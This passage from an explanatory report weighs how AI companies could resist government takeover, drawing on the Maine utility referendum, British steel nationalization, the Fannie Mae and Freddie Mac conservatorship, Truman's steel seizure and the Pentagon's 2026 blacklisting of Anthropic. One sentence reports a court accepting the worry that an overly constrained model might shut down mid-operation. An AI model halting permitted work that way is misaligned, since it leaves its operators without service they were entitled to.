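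The proposal lost by 283,401 votes to 122,961, or about 70 percent to 30, according to the Maine Secretary of State's *Full results for Referendum Election posted online* (2023). The Sun Journal, a Maine newspaper, reported that committees funded almost entirely by the two companies spent nearly $39 million against it, while supporters spent $1.2 million. The committees outspent supporters 32 to 1 and spent about $136 per vote against the takeover. The Edison Electric Institute, the power industry's replacement for the association that collapsed in 1933, gave $80,000 each to the main opposition committee and a group backing a related measure.

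#### The argument about cost

Opponents said the takeover would put Maine $13.5 billion in debt, three times the state budget, according to Ballotpedia's *Maine Question 3, Pine Tree Power Company Initiative (2023)*. Pine Tree Power couldn't use state taxes, so customers would repay the debt through their bills. Supporters replied that a nonprofit could borrow more cheaply and wouldn't have to pay shareholders. Bernie Sanders, who campaigned for the takeover, said the existing system had sent $187 million in profits out of the country in a year.

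At 4 percent interest, a debt of $13.5 billion would cost $540 million a year, nearly three times those profits. That comparison is unfair to Pine Tree Power, because customers' bills were already covering interest on the companies' own debts. The $13.5 billion was also the opponents' estimate. The actual price was uncertain, because a court would set it if the two sides couldn't agree. This uncertainty helped the companies, since supporters couldn't promise lower bills without knowing what the grid would cost. The Concord Monitor's *Maine voters reject power utility takeover, by a wide margin* (2023) called the price the main stumbling block.

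The companies also supported Question 1, which would require a statewide vote before a consumer-owned utility could borrow more than $1 billion. It passed with about 65 percent of the vote. If Question 3 had also passed, the companies could have fought the purchase in a second referendum. AI companies might similarly ask Congress to require a separate vote before any public fund could acquire more than a small stake.

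#### What one question can test

A referendum measures opposition to public ownership more directly than a congressional election does. Question 3 had no candidates or party labels, so voters who said no were rejecting that takeover. Both sides also spent their money on the question itself, whereas the AI super PACs mostly ran advertisements that never mentioned AI.

On the same day, about 86 percent of voters supported Question 2, a ban on election spending by foreign governments and companies they own or influence. The ban was partly aimed at the utilities. Central Maine Power's Spanish parent company had Qatar and Norway among its shareholders, and the Canadian city of Calgary ultimately controlled Versant. Many people therefore voted both to restrict the companies' political spending and to let them keep the grid. Voters who want AI money out of politics may likewise not want the government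 to own AI companies.

But we can't tell from the result how many votes the $39 million changed. A poll in late October had the takeover losing by 56 percent to 31, but the companies had done most of their spending by then, and no comparable poll exists from before the campaign. The companies also had support that may not have come from their spending. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat who had vetoed a similar bill in 2021, opposed the takeover, as did the state's main labor federation and two largest newspapers. Environmental groups were split. One poll found Democrats evenly divided, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Maine voters reject utility takeover after heavy spending from CMP and Versant* (2023).

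Money may not be the only reason Central Maine Power won in 2023, because it had also raised more than its opponents in a 2021 referendum and lost. Its side raised $71.9 million that year and its opponents $27.9 million, but about 59 percent of voters chose to block a transmission line the company wanted to build through the state. A jury later let construction resume. The company's side had a much larger fundraising advantage in 2023, 32 to 1 compared with less than 3 to 1, but it was also defending the status quo, whereas in 2021 it had asked voters to accept something new. Either difference could explain why it won.

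A large gap in spending can also arise because donors expect one side to lose. On the 2023 ballot, supporters of a measure to help independent mechanics repair modern cars spent about $4.8 million, against $108,000 for their opponents, and won 84 percent of the vote. The opponents may have seen little point in spending more, and wealthy supporters of public power may have reached the same conclusion about Question 3.

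Turnout in Maine was only 37 percent, and voters were deciding about companies that billed them every month. The United States has no national referendums, so Congress or the president would decide who owns AI companies. Price would be a weaker argument against the Sanders bill, because the government wouldn't be buying the shares. AI companies would have to argue about pension savings or government control of AI instead, and neither argument is as simple as warning voters that their electricity bills will rise.

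## When governments take over despite powerful owners

Maine's utilities had to win only one vote, while Britain's steel companies had to resist the same party's plan to nationalize them for more than twenty years, and the state took them over twice. The British case concerns nationalization itself, as do the takeover of two American mortgage companies in 2008 and President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic began over contract terms, but it is the best evidence so far of what an AI company can do when a president acts against it without asking Congress.

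### British steel

Labour promised in 1945 to nationalize steel, but left that industry until last because it expected the hardest fight there. The Conservatives dominated the House of Lords, which could then delay a bill for two years. Labour passed a separate law to cut the delay to one year. The Lords accepted the steel bill in November 1949 after the government agreed not to take over the companies until after the next election. Labour barely won that election, but it still took over about 80 companies in February 1951.

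The same weak government that took over steel did not nationalize the sugar refiners, because it had already passed a law for steel but had none for sugar. The change to the Lords' powers also matters for AI companies that rely on 41 friendly senators, because the 60-vote threshold is a Senate rule that a determined majority could change.

The government paid the shareholders in bonds, and each company kept its own name and managers. That made the takeover easy to undo. The Conservatives returned to power in October 1951, passed a law in 1953 to sell the companies, and sold nearly all of them over the next ten years. Sales were slow at first, partly because Labour had promised to take the companies back.

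The steel companies spent more than £1 million on publicity before the 1964 election, but Labour won with a majority of four. Two of its MPs opposed the steel plan, which passed by only 310 votes to 306 after ministers promised to listen to alternatives. Labour had to delay the bill until after the 1966 election, which gave it a majority of nearly 100. It then took over the 14 largest companies, which made about 90 percent of Britain's steel, and merged them into the British Steel Corporation.

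The next Conservative government kept the corporation, and the state didn't sell it until 1988. Heavy losses put off buyers for much of that time, but the merger had also left no separate companies to return. So the owners could delay a government with a tiny majority but not one with a large majority, and a Conservative win at the next election helped them much more while their companies still existed.

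### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from banks, which can then lend the money again. Congress created both, but private shareholders owned them. By 2008 they held or guaranteed more than $5 trillion of mortgages, about half the national total.

They were also famous for their lobbying. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to study the crash, reported in 2011 that the two companies had spent more than $164 million on lobbying from 1999 to 2008. Their employees and political committees gave another $15 million to federal campaigns. Their lobbying spending averaged about $16 million a year, more than five times what OpenAI spent in 2025.

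This seems to have worked well against regulation while the companies were healthy. In 2005 a Senate committee approved a bill to create a much stronger regulator for them. The Associated Press later discovered that Freddie Mac had secretly paid a consulting firm $2 million to turn Republican senators against it. The bill never reached a floor vote.

By July 2008 house prices were falling and investors doubted that either Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac could survive. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked Congress for emergency powers on July 13, and President George W. Bush signed the Housing and Economic Recovery Act 17 days later. It let the Treasury lend to the companies and buy their shares. It also created a new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which could put either company into conservatorship. A conservator takes over the powers of the directors, officers and shareholders,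 and runs the business. Directors who consented to conservatorship in good faith would not be liable to shareholders.

Paulson recalls in the memoir *On the Brink* (2010) telling Bush that officials would "move quickly and take them by surprise". On Friday, September 5, 2008, Paulson, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the companies' regulator, James Lockhart, met the chief executives of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The boards consented on Saturday, and the government announced the takeover on Sunday. It replaced both chief executives and promised up to $100 billion to keep each company solvent. In return it got the right to buy 79.9 percent of each company's common stock for almost nothing. Fannie Mae's shares fell about 90 percent on Monday.

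Lockhart also ordered both companies to stop all lobbying immediately. Lobbying could hardly have saved them by then. Their lobbyists knew how to stop a bill, but the companies needed money, and only the government would provide enough. Their creditors, who included foreign central banks, wanted the government to back the companies' debts, even if shareholders lost nearly everything. Broadcom might take a similar view if Anthropic couldn't repay what it had borrowed to rent chips.

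No regulator can put an AI company into conservatorship. An AI company's failure also wouldn't stop Americans from buying homes, as the failure of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could have, so officials might let it fail. But in 2008 Congress took less than three weeks to create the power it wanted, and the two mortgage companies' political allies had strong reasons to vote for it.

### Truman and the steel mills

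In the spring of 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike for higher pay. The companies refused to pay it unless the government let them raise prices by more than its wartime controls allowed. On April 8, hours before the strike was due to begin, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills, without a new law or the owners' consent. The companies' managers kept running the mills on the government's behalf.

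The companies' lawyers went to a judge's house that night. The next evening Clarence Randall, the president of Inland Steel, answered Truman on national radio and television and accused him of repaying a political debt to the unions. The companies also made their case in newspaper advertisements. A government lawyer then helped the companies by telling a district judge that only elections and impeachment could limit a president's power in an emergency, which alarmed many newspapers that had no particular sympathy for steel companies.

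The judge ruled against Truman on April 29. The Supreme Court agreed on June 2, by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The case took 55 days. Truman returned the mills at once, and the workers went on strike for about seven weeks.

The publicity may have affected the result. William Rehnquist, a clerk at the court that year and later its chief justice, wrote in *The Supreme Court* (1987) that public opinion had turned against the government and considerably influenced the justices. He was well placed to observe this, but it is one person's impression, and the companies also had a strong legal case.

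#### Why earlier laws mattered

Justice Hugo Black, who as a senator had exposed the utilities' faked telegrams, wrote the court's opinion. He found that no law authorized the seizure and that the Constitution gave Truman no power to order it on his own. He held that it was up to Congress to decide whether to take private property to settle a labor dispute.

Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done about them. A president who acts with Congress's permission is in the strongest position. If Congress has taken no position, the president's authority is uncertain and may depend on events. A president who defies Congress is in the weakest position, and can rely only on constitutional powers that Congress can't take away.

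Truman was in the weakest position because Congress, while writing a law on strikes in 1947, had considered letting the government seize plants and rejected the idea. Two other laws, including the Defense Production Act, did permit seizures under certain conditions. Truman's lawyers admitted that he hadn't met them, and called the Act's procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. Woodrow Wilson had no such trouble when he took over the railroads in 1917, because Congress had already given him the power.

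### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

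That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. It said that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law. The restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude, and it couldn't change the model or shut it off after delivery.

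On Tuesday, February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei until 5 p.m. on Friday to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. A senior Pentagon official said Hegseth would do both, according to Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. The threats were inconsistent, since they treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential.

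Amodei refused in a public statement on Thursday. On Friday, about an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the changeover. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense. The formal designations followed within a week, under two laws. Hegseth never carried out the Defense Production Act threat.

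#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26, a month after the ultimatum, and struck them down in August, though the Pentagon could still buy its AI from another company. The law behind one of the designations was meant for enemies who might sabotage military systems, and the Pentagon had justified using it with a four-page memo. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

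Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers, which was the claim closest to *Youngstown*. Anthropic won mostly because it had spoken out and officials had attacked it on social media for doing so. A company would have had a weaker case if it had negotiated quietly before losing its business, or if the president had not made his reasons public.

The court in Washington, which was reviewing the other designation, sided with the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the designation because it thought one company's financial losses mattered less than the military's choice of AI suppliers during the war with Iran. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority accepted Hegseth's worry that an overly constrained model might shut down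 during an operation.

Anthropic had plenty of support in that case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists 15 outside briefs for the company in April and one for the government. The supporters included civil liberties groups, technology trade associations, 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services and a group of Catholic theologians. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief as individuals, but neither company filed one in its own name. OpenAI had announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's order against Anthropic. The briefs may have helped Anthropic's reputation, but two of the three judges ruled against it.

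On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive branch since 2018. The court had not decided by late November. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from the military systems covered by its remaining designation. Under Lin's ruling, Trump's ban on other agencies using Claude and Hegseth's order to contractors have no legal force.

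The dispute has hurt Anthropic without crippling it. The company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, but its revenue was approaching $47 billion a year in May, and in November it sold a record amount of stock. The government also kept seeking Anthropic's technology, which gives the company structural power that no super PAC can buy. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. By mid-April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model that is unusually good at finding security flaws, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it.

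### What the Defense Production Act can compel

None of this gave the government a share of Anthropic, and the Defense Production Act wouldn't have either. Title I of the act lets a president make a company accept government contracts and fill them before other customers' orders. The company keeps its shares, its board and its profits, and the government pays for what it orders.

Compelled service could still come close to nationalization if the orders were large enough. If the Pentagon claimed a tenth of a laboratory's computers, the owners would still run a business. But if it claimed nearly all of them for years and decided which models to train, it would hold most of the control, even if private shareholders still owned the company. This is one way an administration might arrive at the national project Aschenbrenner predicted.

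The Act has limits that would have helped Anthropic in court. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from", which suggests that Claude was easy to replace.

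Federal rules under the Act also let a supplier turn down an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were part of those terms. The government could have replied that the rules cover only commercial terms, like price and payment. Either way, ordering Anthropic to remove a contract clause would be much easier than ordering it to produce a new model. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) described the threat as one to force Anthropic to tailor its model to the military's needs. That could mean ordering engineers to retrain Claude, and unwilling engineers can do the work badly or quit.

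When Truman seized the mills, the Act also let presidents requisition property. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A president who used the Act to take over OpenAI today would be claiming a power that Congress granted and then let lapse, which looks a lot like the weakest position Jackson described. A court might disagree, because letting a law expire isn't quite the same as rejecting it.

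One old seizure power, Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, still lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for military goods. The government must pay fair compensation. Congress wrote the law with factories in mind, and nobody knows whether it would cover an AI model running in another company's data center.

AI companies could usefully lobby over these details. Most of the Act's powers were set to expire on September 30, 2026, so Congress has to keep deciding whether to renew them. In April a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend them for five years but allow compulsory contracts only in declared emergencies. This limit is modest because presidents can declare national emergencies themselves. A clause excluding AI models, or requiring the government to accept a supplier's safety terms, would protect the companies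 more. Few voters would notice such a clause, and Culpepper's research suggests that companies do best on provisions that get little public attention.

### Bills, orders and rescues

How well a defense works depends on how the government tries to take control.

| Defense | Against a bill | Against an executive order | When the company needs rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying Congress | Strong, unless a large majority is determined | Weak on the day, useful years earlier | Weak, because the company wants Congress to act |
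| Advertising | Useful over months or years | May influence judges and officials | Little use |
| Lawsuits | Mostly about compensation | Strong if no law permits the order | Weak once the directors consent |
| Winning the next election | Can reverse a takeover if the companies still exist | A new president can withdraw the order | Slow, because the company may still need public money |
| Staff and technology the state needs | Strong if staff would leave | Strong | Weaker as cash runs out and staff leave |

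An AI company has the best chance of preventing nationalization when the government needs to pass a bill, because the company has plenty of time and many stages at which to stop it. But British steel companies, even with money and publicity, couldn't stop a party that promised for two decades to nationalize them and eventually won a large majority. No American party has made such a promise about AI, and Sanders's bill has no cosponsor.

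An executive order leaves companies less time to respond and makes most of the industry's political spending irrelevant. Leading the Future's millions of dollars couldn't have helped Anthropic between Tuesday and Friday. Courts can help, but they took weeks to act in both the steel case and Anthropic's, and judges defer more to a president during a war. A company may have to survive on its own money for months while it waits. Anthropic could afford to, but a smaller company that depended on military contracts probably would have accepted Hegseth's terms.

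A rescue is the most dangerous of the three for shareholders. The company has asked for help, so it can't easily refuse the conditions, and its directors may face more trouble for refusing than for agreeing. OpenAI is more exposed to this than Anthropic because it loses far more money and has had trouble raising $20 billion. Suing afterwards protects shareholders much less than having cash at the time. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's shareholders spent years challenging a 2012 agreement that sent nearly all the companies' profits to the Treasury, but in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the conservator had acted within the powers Congress gave it in 2008.
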